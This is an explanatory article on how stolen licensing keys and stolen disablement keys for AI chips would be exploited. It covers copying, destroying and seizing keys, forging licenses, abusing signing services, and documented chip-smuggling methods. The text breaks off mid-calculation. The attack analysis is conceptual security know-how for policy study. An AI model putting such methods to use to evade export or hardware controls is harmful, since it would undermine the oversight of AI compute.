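# Stolen licensing keys and stolen disablement keys for AI chips: who gains and who is hurt

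## What are the two keys, and does any AI chip use them?

Licensing keys and disablement keys are secret numbers that a chipmaker or government could use to control whether an AI chip runs. It would use a licensing key to sign the permissions a chip needs in order to work, and a disablement key to authenticate commands that make a working chip stop. Researchers and some lawmakers want such controls mainly to keep advanced chips away from countries barred from buying them. A thief with either key would gain part of that control, and the damage would depend a good deal on which key was stolen.

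Both keys are still mostly proposals. As of December 2026, no chipmaker has announced an AI chip that stops running if it lacks permission or if it receives an outside command, so there are no such keys to steal yet. However, much of the underlying technology already exists.

### Chips, firmware and signatures

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training and running a system such as a chatbot. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors, or GPUs, and the American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Developers of the most advanced systems link huge numbers of these chips together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one developer that uses more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to the paper, people who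 want to govern AI look to hardware because data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold. High-end data-center AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them could leave nearly all other chips unaffected.

Firmware is the software built into a chip or its circuit board. It starts the chip and manages its power and memory before the owner's programs can run. This lets firmware keep the rest of the chip from working, so it is the natural place for a license check or a stop command.

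Before a chip acts on a message from outside, it has to check who sent it. Digital signatures make this possible with a pair of linked numbers. The signer keeps one number, the private key, secret and can share the other, the public key, with anyone. A factory can build the public key into every chip. To sign a message, the signer's computer reduces it to a fixed-length value called a hash, then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The chip computes the hash itself and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches.

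RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows the arithmetic. Let $n$ be the product of two prime numbers, $e$ the public exponent and $d$ the private one. For a hash $h$, the signature is

$$s = h^d \bmod n,$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division, and the checker accepts the signature if $s^e \bmod n = h$. With toy numbers, take $n = 5 \times 11 = 55$, $e = 3$ and $d = 27$. If the message has the hash 2, the signer computes $2^{27}$, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 18. The chip cubes 18 to get 5,832, divides by 55 and is left with 2, which matches. If a forger alters the message so that its hash becomes 7, the old signature no longer fits, and working out a new one takes the private exponent. Anybody can find that exponent here, because anybody can split 55 into 5 and 11. In real use $n$ has more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way for today's computers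 to factor a well-chosen number of that size. Newer schemes use different arithmetic but divide the labor in the same way.

Someone who takes a chip apart finds only the public key, which cannot be used to sign anything. A valid signature proves only that somebody used the private key, so the chip cannot distinguish the rightful holder from a thief.

Secure boot is the most common use of signatures inside chips. When the chip powers on, a small piece of code that nobody can alter after manufacture loads the firmware, computes its hash and checks the signature against a public key fixed in the hardware. The chip runs the firmware only if the check succeeds, and the firmware can then check the next layer of software in the same way. The chipmaker signs its firmware with a private key called the firmware-signing key, which is already in everyday use, unlike the licensing and disablement keys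 for AI chips. Licensing and disablement would also depend on keeping the firmware-signing key secret, because anyone who has it can sign firmware that skips the license check or ignores the stop command.

### The licensing key and the disablement key

A license here is a signed message that allows a chip a set amount of use, after which the chip stops or slows down. It is different from an export license, which is a government's permission to ship goods abroad. The fullest early description is in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules called for one, it had a current license specific to that chip. The firmware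 would have to be up to date because an old version with a known flaw still carries a genuine signature. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically.

The terms "license key" and "licensing key" are easy to confuse. CNAS calls the renewed permission a "license key", by analogy with the codes that unlock paid software. The licensing key is the private key that signs those permissions. It would stay with a signing service, meaning the guarded computers and staff that use it. Stealing a license key is like stealing a monthly bus pass, which gives the thief free rides until the end of the month, whereas stealing the licensing key is like stealing the machine that prints the passes, which lets the thief supply the whole town.

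Reber, who opposes remote off switches for chips, compares a chip that has one to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on Nvidia's company blog. The disablement key is like that remote. Reber objects to the dealer having it, but a thief having it would be worse, especially if the same remote worked on every car the dealer had ever sold. That is the realistic case for chips, because a chipmaker could build the same public key into a whole fleet, meaning all the chips that obey the same key.

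### Stopping by default and running by default

The two keys belong to opposite designs. A licensing key is for a chip that stops by default. Without new permission, the chip uses up its allowance and halts. The CNAS module is an example of this design. A disablement key is for a chip that runs by default. It works indefinitely unless it receives a valid command to stop, which is roughly what people mean by a kill switch.

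Licenses work better than stop commands against smuggled chips. A smuggler can block a stop command by keeping the chip off the internet, but a license expires wherever the chip is. The issuer can shut off a licensed chip by declining to sign its next license. The drawback is that every honest owner depends on a steady supply of licenses. A stop command avoids that dependence and takes effect as soon as the chip receives it, whereas withholding the next license may take thirty days to work if each license lasts that long. A designer can put both into the same chip.

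Governments and researchers want either key mainly for export control. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but buyers have found ways around the restrictions. In late November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that servers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia a year earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Chips like these are called diverted chips, meaning they were stolen, smuggled or resold to someone not allowed to have them. The number of diverted chips is in dispute. Parameter, a stock-market news site, reported that federal investigators found networks that had moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. According to the Argentine outlet Infobae, Nvidia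 told MIT Technology Review that the diversion authorities and the press had found was insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has.

CNAS argues that ordinary export controls must be very broad to work, which hurts American firms and annoys partner countries, and that they are still hard to enforce. Controls inside the chip would let the government target particular users. O'Gara and colleagues argue that a state worried about smuggling through third countries might otherwise stop all sales to those countries. If it could find and deactivate diverted chips, sales could continue. They also suggest that Nvidia might like to use such controls to enforce its terms of service against customers who buy cheap gaming chips in bulk for AI training.

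Other motives are longer-term. O'Gara and colleagues describe what they call offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only if it has a license, as a tool for a future in which AI is dangerous enough to warrant it. It could also give states that do not trust each other some confidence that the other side is keeping to an agreement. They also list loss of control over AI systems among the risks that call for oversight. A stop command's advantage over a license is clearest in an emergency halt, when a large set of chips must be shut down within minutes but their licenses have weeks left to run.

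None of this would work for long on today's hardware. CNAS found that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the needed features, but their makers did not generally design them to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work to add that protection. It also suggested that a firmware update could add an early, weaker form of license to chips about to be exported. If that is right, the first licensing key for AI chips could arrive well before any chip designed to use one.

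### What exists in December 2026

CNAS notes that hardware licenses already have some commercial history. A clear precedent is Intel On Demand, a scheme for server processors rather than AI chips, which Intel introduced with the Xeon processors it launched in January 2023. Some of those processors left the factory with certain features switched off, including circuits that speed up encryption and data compression. A customer who later wanted a feature could pay for it and receive an authenticated activation file for that particular processor. The processor checked the file and turned the feature on. The resemblance to an AI chip license is limited, because a Xeon still worked without the extra features. Forging Intel's activations would have let customers use features without paying Intel, which is much less serious than supplying computing power to a state under export controls.

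Nvidia publicly opposes any disablement mechanism in its chips. Reber's post states that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". According to Taipei Times (2025), the post came out in English and Chinese on 5 August 2025, a week after the Chinese government had summoned Nvidia over American proposals to put tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia therefore had a Chinese audience to reassure as well as an American one to persuade, which makes it an interested party when it describes what its chips contain.

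The argument should still be judged on its merits, though. Reber points out that GPUs run inside hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and argues that a built-in off switch would help hackers and create a single point of failure. He cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with its keys to be held in escrow, and in which researchers then found serious flaws. He objects to disabling chips without the user's knowledge and consent. As worded, that objection doesn't cover a license that the buyer knew about and accepted, and CNAS expressly rejects secret back doors. But telling the buyer doesn't protect the key, so the worry about a single point of failure still applies to any design in which one key governs many chips. CNAS would prefer to confine the controls mostly to data-center chips, which would spare most of the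 scanners and cars.

Congress has so far focused on locating chips. In the spring of 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, planned a bill to track chips after sale and prevent them from booting if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. He then co-sponsored U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which included only the tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker.

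The committee's text requires a "chip security mechanism", which a company could provide without creating a licensing key or a disablement key. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the relevant passages in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Its purpose is "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern." The Commerce Department would choose among the options and would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) reads the bill the same way and lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as the likely measures. Infobae, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the law would reveal where chips are but would give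 nobody the power to deactivate diverted ones.

The Act is close to passage but is not yet law. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (4 December 2026) that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, with minimal changes. Both chambers must still pass the defense bill, as they have every year for half a century. The chip industry resisted, and its trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this",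 though they put nothing in writing. The article adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the exchange.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia took a voluntary step toward tracking its chips. It announced that certain foreign companies that rent out computing power for AI would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which confirms the identity and location of their chips so that the Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the software dates from 2025 and covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will apply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

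Fleet Intelligence uses neither of the two keys. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that the customer installs on its servers. It collects readings from the chips without changing anything on them and sends the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations it adds cryptographic attestation, in which the chip produces signed evidence about itself and an outsider checks it, roughly the reverse of a license. When the tool first came out, Parameter reported that, according to Nvidia, it had no remote shutdown capability. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the tool does not provide data directly to Nvidia and cannot by itself identify smuggled stock. The claim about data seems to conflict with Nvidia running the cloud service, unless Nvidia hosts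 data that it does not itself consult. The claim about smuggled stock is plausible either way, since a smuggler has no reason to install the program.

The part of Foster's plan that the Chip Security Act left out is the closest thing to a current proposal for a licensing key. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill the following year, under which advanced processors would need licenses to operate. According to Infobae, each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. According to a Hebrew-language ynet report, *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, a chip could not operate at all without an active license, and the bill is expected early in 2027. On either account, chips would be disabled by default unless they had a valid license, at least when someone switched them on. Neither account mentions who would hold the licensing key, how long a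 license would last, or whether a chip would have to renew it while running, and a thief's gains would depend heavily on all of these.

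## What happens if a key is copied, destroyed or seized?

A key is a number, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. The rightful holder, the chipmaker or government that is supposed to have the key, may not notice. A thief's options depend partly on whether the rightful holder still has a working copy.

Copying a key leaves both the thief and the rightful holder with it. Destroying a key leaves nobody with it. Seizing a key leaves only the thief with it, which means either taking a copy and destroying all the others or taking over the signing service together with its backups. The results for the two designs are almost mirror images:

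| Event | Chip that stops by default (licensing key) | Chip that runs by default (disablement key) |
|---|---|---|
| Key copied | The thief can authorize chips but cannot stop anyone's | The thief can stop chips |
| Key destroyed | Every chip stops once its allowance runs out | Chips keep running and nobody can stop them |
| Key seized | The thief chooses which chips run | The thief has the only off switch |

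The licensing column draws mainly on *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which proposes building thousands of small license-checking circuits into each AI chip. Despite the title, the design uses a licensing key, because the chip stops unless it has a valid license. Petrie lists three attacks on the system outside the chip: theft of the key, deletion of the key, and disruption of the network that carries licenses. Seizure isn't on the list, but it amounts to theft and deletion together. The list doesn't cover disablement keys either, so the disablement column rests on reasoning about how stop commands work.

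A design's name is a poor guide to which key it uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed controls, including one called "remote disablement". As Ansari describes it, the authority disables a chip mostly by not renewing its license, so it is a licensing design. Ansari judges that both this design and off-switches built into the chip still need research before anyone could deploy them.

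### Copying

In Petrie's off-switch design, each checking circuit keeps an allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The circuit generates a random number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the signing service. The service signs a license that is valid only for that nonce. The circuit checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit halts the part of the chip it controls.

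A thief with a copied licensing key can make valid licenses for any chip in the fleet, which Petrie judges to be a complete bypass of the off-switch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also names forged licenses as a key risk to enforcement. But a license in this scheme can only add to a chip's allowance, so the thief cannot use the key to take allowance away from an honest owner, and the key's rightful holder can keep renewing that owner's licenses.

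This depends on the chip checking more than the license's signature. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that would add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update. The chip would have to reject unreasonable allowances, such as negative ones. Without that check, a signed license for a negative amount might work as a stop command.

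A thief who copies a disablement key can use it to stop chips. The rightful holder's copy doesn't prevent this, because the chip accepts a valid command from either of them. The holder can use that copy to restart the chips only if the design includes a restart command. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when it receives an authenticated message. Forzani tested what the thesis calls "toggle semantics", which presumably means that one valid message switches the chip off and another switches it back on. With a circuit like that, the rightful holder could restart chips that the thief had stopped, but the thief could then stop them again.

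In Forzani's design, a thief could also get the key from a chip. Each chip checks messages against a secret key stored on it, and anyone who knows that key can produce valid messages. A thief who extracted the key from one chip would therefore have a working disablement key for that chip, and for the whole fleet if every chip shared the same key. Petrie's off-switch avoids this by storing only a public key on the chip.

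A thief who copies a disablement key still has to get the stop command to the chip. Petrie rejected stop commands because they may never reach a hidden, disconnected chip, and a thief would face the same difficulty. The copied key therefore mostly threatens chips that are connected and easy to find, as those in an honest owner's data center usually are.

### Destruction

If someone destroyed every copy of a licensing key, Petrie concludes, the chips would be permanently disabled. They wouldn't all stop at once, however. Suppose each license lasts $L$ days of normal use and the fleet's renewal dates are evenly spread. After $t$ days without new licenses, the share of chips that have stopped is

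$$\frac{t}{L} \quad \text{for } t \le L.$$

With thirty-day licenses, a third of the fleet would be down after ten days and all of it after thirty.

A power cut would make this much worse in the off-switch design. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that restarts needs a new license immediately, even if it had four weeks left. Its owner can't keep spare licenses, because each license works with only one nonce.

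The firmware design is more forgiving because a chip can store several licenses in advance, so an owner with spares could get through both a restart and the loss of the signing service. But Petrie treats stockpiles as a weakness, because they would also let owners keep computing after a regulator had halted approvals. The paper suggests that regulators demand proof that old licenses have been used before they issue more, which would also limit the reserve that honest owners could rely on if a key were lost.

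Network disruption has the same effect on a chip as key deletion, since no license arrives in either case, but a network can be repaired. Petrie's remedies for disruption are licenses that last for days and emergency routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. These can delay the effects of a deletion, but only a surviving copy of the key can make new licenses. Petrie therefore recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places. Each backup also gives thieves another chance to copy the key, although encryption makes the copy harder to use.

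Whether the damage is permanent depends on where the chip stores the matching public key. The off-switch design wires it into the circuit, where nobody can change it, so the chips would be permanently unusable unless the designer had also wired in the public key for a spare private key. The firmware design stores the public key in the firmware, so the chipmaker could create a new key pair and sign an update containing the new public key. That would make the chips usable again as long as a halted chip could still install updates.

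Some designs slow the chip down instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, a research organization, in which an unlicensed GPU falls back to 1% of its performance. A fleet of 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000, which might keep a few essential services running but would do little for a company that rents out computing power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers chip controls as a basis for treaties, suggests a more generous fallback in which chips whose permission had lapsed could still do small-scale computing. According to the paper, this would probably be very hard to build into early versions.

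Destroying a disablement key does nothing to a running chip. The chip's owner can keep using it, and the key's rightful holder may discover the loss only in an emergency, when nobody can sign the stop command. But a chip that somebody had already stopped would stay off if restarting it needed the same key. Disrupting the network also leaves chips running.

Reber's warning that kill switches create "single points of failure" is therefore more persuasive when a disablement key is held by someone who would misuse it than when the key is lost. Hospital scanners would stay on if their disablement key were lost, whereas losing a licensing key would turn them off, if anyone put licensing in chips of that kind.

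### Seizure

A thief who wants to be the only holder of a key has to find every backup, because if one copy survives elsewhere, the thief has only copied the key. Seizure is therefore more likely to happen through a takeover than a burglary. For example, a government could take control of the company that runs the signing service, or a group of insiders could lock everyone else out.

A thief who seizes a licensing key, rather than copying it, becomes the only one who can issue licenses. The thief can then refuse licenses as well as supply them, and any chips refused a license stop when their allowances run out. Al Ramiah and colleagues count it as a strength of licensing that an authority can deny renewals even to chips with no network connection, and the thief would gain the same power. The common reassurance that a stolen licensing key cannot stop anybody's chips therefore holds only when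 the key is copied.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a way to govern AI agents already in use, argues more generally that whoever holds the key that signs licenses is the governing authority. On this view, the choice of key holder is a basic assumption of the scheme and should not be left to engineers as a detail.

A party with a lawful role in signing could also disable chips, by withholding its signature. In the basic arrangement that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes, several states must all sign each firmware update, and each update expires after a set period, such as three months. The chips lock down if no new update arrives. A state that had found a way around the lock on its own chips could therefore refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. The paper's remedy is to let a smaller number of signers, perhaps a majority,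 extend the life of the current update. Without that remedy, a single state could stop the chips as the holder of a seized key could, although it could not authorize them alone.

Seizing a disablement key instead of copying it gives a thief less additional power than seizing a licensing key does, because a copy of the disablement key is already enough to stop chips. But the rightful holder can no longer stop diverted chips or restart chips that the thief has stopped, which would put the thief in a stronger position to demand payment. Every chip still keeps running until it receives a command from the thief, whereas a thief with a seized licensing key can shut down a fleet by issuing no new licenses.

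A foreign buyer may see little difference between the lawful holder of either key and a thief who has seized it. Ansari argues that the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it would concentrate power over other countries' chips in a way many states would find unacceptable. Better security at the signing service wouldn't address that objection.

### Stealing the key and using the signing service

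Petrie recommends storing the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without releasing the key. But Sambrook and Sovio (2026) explain in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that such a device will sign any request that reaches it through a valid session, whether or not its operator intended the request. An intruder who controls the computers that send the requests can therefore get messages signed without obtaining the key.

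An intruder who uses the signing service without copying the key can sign messages only until staff lock the intruder out. Until then, the service can limit how many messages the intruder signs and keep a record of them. A thief who copies the key can sign messages on another computer, with no limit and no record, for as long as chips trust the key. Locking out an intruder doesn't cancel messages the service has already signed, and how much damage those can do depends on the design.

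Nonces keep that damage small. The intruder can obtain licenses only for chips whose current nonces are at hand, and each of those chips needs another license when its allowance runs out or it loses power. The firmware design gives the intruder more, because the service can sign licenses long before a chip uses them. Petrie's example license allows $10^{15}$ clock cycles. For a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles per second, this comes to

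$$\frac{10^{15}}{2 \times 10^{9}} = 500{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or just under six days, so 64 such licenses would cover a whole year. A single license could cover the year too if the chip accepted a large enough allowance. *Resourced Authority* includes a safeguard against that, a maximum that the hardware enforces and that no license can exceed.

With a disablement key, temporary use of the service is much closer to outright theft. One command is enough to disable a chip, and the chip acts on it almost immediately. Forzani's circuit takes about 1,376 clock cycles to authenticate a message, which is less than a millionth of a second at the same speed. Even if staff found and removed an intruder within an hour, the intruder might already have disabled every connected chip in the fleet. But only the staff could then use the key, so if the design had a restart command, they could bring the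 chips back without the intruder stopping them again.

It would also help to know exactly what the intruder had signed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests holding each signing key in a device that puts a serial number on everything it signs, to stop a government from secretly approving two conflicting updates. The paper leaves the details to further research. The same numbering would let a signing service's staff look for signatures they couldn't account for, but it wouldn't reveal messages that a thief had signed elsewhere with a copied key.

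### When one key does both jobs

The table treats the two keys as separate, but someone with the firmware-signing key can do what either key allows. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key sits inside the firmware, and only the chipmaker's signature on that firmware protects it from alteration. Someone with the firmware-signing key could remove the license check or the stop command, substitute a different public key, or sign a version that never lets the chip compute. Petrie therefore treats the firmware-signing key as a secret to guard alongside the regulator's own key, and warns that an employee could insert a back door without stealing either key.

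Such firmware does nothing until a chip installs it. The holder of a diverted chip would willingly install a version that skips the license check, but an honest owner would install one that halts the chip only if tricked or if their data center installs updates automatically. The chipmaker may also be able to withdraw trust from a stolen key. According to Nvidia documentation quoted by Petrie, the H100's security features include key revocation and rollback protection, which prevents a chip from returning to older firmware. Rollback protection wouldn't block a thief's new version, since the thief could give it a higher version number.

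Building the mechanism into fixed circuits removes part of this problem. In the off-switch design, the public key and the license check are both in hardware, so no firmware can forge a permission or skip the check. The chip still needs a way to send nonces out and bring licenses in, and Petrie suggests using a small on-chip processor. The design treats that processor as untrusted, so malicious firmware on it could not forge permissions, but it could fail to deliver genuine licenses, which would halt the chip. The firmware-signing key could therefore still work as a disablement key, though not as a licensing key.

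A copied licensing key can also act as a partial disablement key. In the firmware design, each license has a number, and the chip accepts a license only if its number is higher than any it has used before. This prevents an owner from using the same license twice. But if a forged license with a very high number reached the chip, the chip would reject genuine licenses with lower numbers, so a thief with a copied licensing key might be able to stop it. Petrie proposes storing the highest number used in memory that can only count upward, so the chipmaker could not simply reset it afterwards.

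Designers can avoid this without giving up protection against reuse. A chip could refuse any license whose number is too far ahead of the last one. A chip that uses a fresh nonce for each license has no record of the last number to corrupt, and the firmware paper describes a version of the nonce design for chips that lack secure memory. Designers who want both licenses and stop commands in the same chip should also use a separate key for each. If one key signed both, a thief who copied it could run diverted chips and halt everyone else's.

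## What does a thief gain from a licensing key?

A thief who copies a licensing key can run chips that the rightful holder would have refused to license, or help other people run them. The key provides only permission, so it is worthless to a thief who has no locked chips and no customers who have them. How easily the thief can turn the key into computing power or money depends on what a chip checks before it accepts a license.

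### Getting a forged license past the chip

In Petrie's firmware design, a license is a small signed file that specifies the chip it is for, a license number and how many clock cycles it allows. When a chip starts up or uses up its current allowance, it searches its memory for a license that passes four checks. If it finds one, it records the license number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally while the meter counts down. Otherwise it requests a license and does not compute.

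| What the chip checks | What a forger with the licensing key has to do |
|---|---|
| The license names this chip's device ID | Read the ID from the chip and put it in the license |
| The license number is higher than any the chip has used | Choose a higher number |
| The allowance is reasonable | Keep it below any maximum the firmware sets |
| The signature matches the regulator's public key | Sign with the stolen key |

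Only the signature requires a secret. The chip's owner can read the device ID, because honest owners need it to request licenses, and anybody can choose a plausible number and allowance. A forger who gets every field right still needs the key to sign the license, and with the key can pass all four checks without tampering with the chip.

The checks still apply to any license the thief signs. A forged license works on one chip, once, for the amount it states, so a buyer can't copy it onto other chips or load it again later. The checks meant to stop owners from cheating would therefore also protect the thief's sales.

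Instead of stealing a key, a smuggler could attack the chip itself. Petrie lists possible attacks such as tampering with the meter's wiring and disabling the part that halts the chip. These might need expensive equipment, and an attacker would have to repeat the work on every chip. Petrie considers it most important to block attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. A stolen key makes such an attack possible, because the thief can forge a license for each additional chip at little extra cost.

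Petrie's later off-switch design makes the thief work harder, because each of a chip's thousands of circuits accepts only a license for its current nonce. That license works only in that circuit and only once, so the nonce replaces both the device ID and the license number. A thief with the key can still sign a valid license, but only after the circuit has produced its nonce.

One of Petrie's calculations assumes 1,000 circuits per chip and two licenses per circuit per day. At that rate, a thief with 10,000 chips would have to make

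$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 2 = 20 \text{ million}$$

licenses a day, or about 230 a second. An ordinary server can sign faster than that, so computing the signatures isn't the obstacle. The thief has to collect the nonces and return the licenses every day for as long as the chips are in use.

Some versions of the design would limit what one stolen key could unlock. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would confine the thief to one batch. Petrie also suggests mixing in circuits that check licenses in other ways. For example, a circuit could hold thousands of secret bits and accept a license only if it contained the bits specified by the nonce. The licensing key wouldn't unlock those circuits, so the thief would also have to steal the authority's record of their secrets. If the thief left some of them locked, the chip would give faulty results, because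 the circuits control basic operations such as addition.

### What the thief still needs

The thief's gain can be written as

$$\text{gain} = N \times (V_{\text{licensed}} - V_{\text{locked}}),$$

where $N$ is the number of chips the thief or the thief's customers hold that obey the key and cannot get genuine licenses, and the two $V$s are what such a chip is worth with and without a license. If $N$ is zero, so is the gain, however good the forgeries are.

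Somebody also has to run the chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. Training a large model requires fast links between chips, as well as engineers who can keep the system working when parts fail. Nvidia, which makes the H100, says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. A government or a large cloud company could manage all this, but most criminals could not, so a criminal who stole a licensing key would probably look for a buyer with a data center.

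Today's diverted chips wouldn't count toward $N$. The H100s and B200s that smugglers have already moved to China don't check for licenses, so a licensing key would add nothing to their value. Governments could require the check on new chips or add it to old ones through a firmware update, but someone holding diverted chips has no reason to install it. $N$ would therefore start near zero and grow only as people diverted chips that required licenses.

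If licensing worked, few people would want to buy diverted chips, because the chips would soon stop working. A stolen key could bring the demand back. Diverted chips work on arrival today, so the present trade suggests how many chips smugglers could move with a stolen key.

### The market for diverted chips

Estimates of AI chip smuggling into China have risen quickly. CNAS (2023) expected smugglers to bring in only hundreds of controlled chips that year, or perhaps a few thousand. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

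CNAS modeled two smuggling routes with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total, to show how widely the totals vary. In one route, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies in third countries, place large orders directly with server makers and re-export some of the chips. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called those data patchy and probably unreliable.

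The research group Epoch AI has since published a higher estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It calculates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's total AI computing capacity. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer B200 counts as more than one H100, so the number of chips is lower, with a median estimate of 466,000.

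Epoch estimated the smuggled total in two ways. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, reduced the sum to allow for claims that might be false or overstated, and then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the likely sales of each, which gave a median of about 700,000.

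The agreement is encouraging, but weaker support than it seems. The diversion figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Two cases also account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in the alleged diversions. In one of them, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia counted only 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has shown that all the missing chips went to China. Epoch also borrowed much of the vendor method from the CNAS study, so the two are not independent.

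A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* provides a separate check using customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is what smuggling through Malaysia would produce. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted diverted chips in six months of government records and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

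The alleged cases of diversion alone come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. The exact total is uncertain, but even if half of those allegations were wrong, the remainder would still be substantial. That makes it hard to accept Nvidia's description of known diversion as a drop in the ocean.

The larger of Epoch's two main cases reached court in March 2026, when federal prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. One of them, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, as The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping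 Nvidia Chips To China*. The third defendant was a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the charges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes the alleged method. A company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, and others repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. They shipped at least $510 million worth in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. To pass a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker set up thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse and used a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers.

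A license check would have made this scheme harder, because a device ID can't be peeled off and the real servers would have needed new licenses in China. But the smugglers might not have needed a stolen key. The front company could have told the regulator that the chips were running in Southeast Asia, obtained genuine licenses and forwarded them. Petrie expects smugglers to need such false applications. Lying to the regulator is therefore cheaper than buying forged licenses. But each application gives the regulator another reason to inspect, and the licenses stop if an inspector finds the chips missing. Access to a stolen key would let a smuggler get licenses without submitting applications that could prompt an inspection.

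### Running one's own chips

The simplest use of the key is to run chips the thief already has. Suppose a thief has 10,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Over 100 days they would perform

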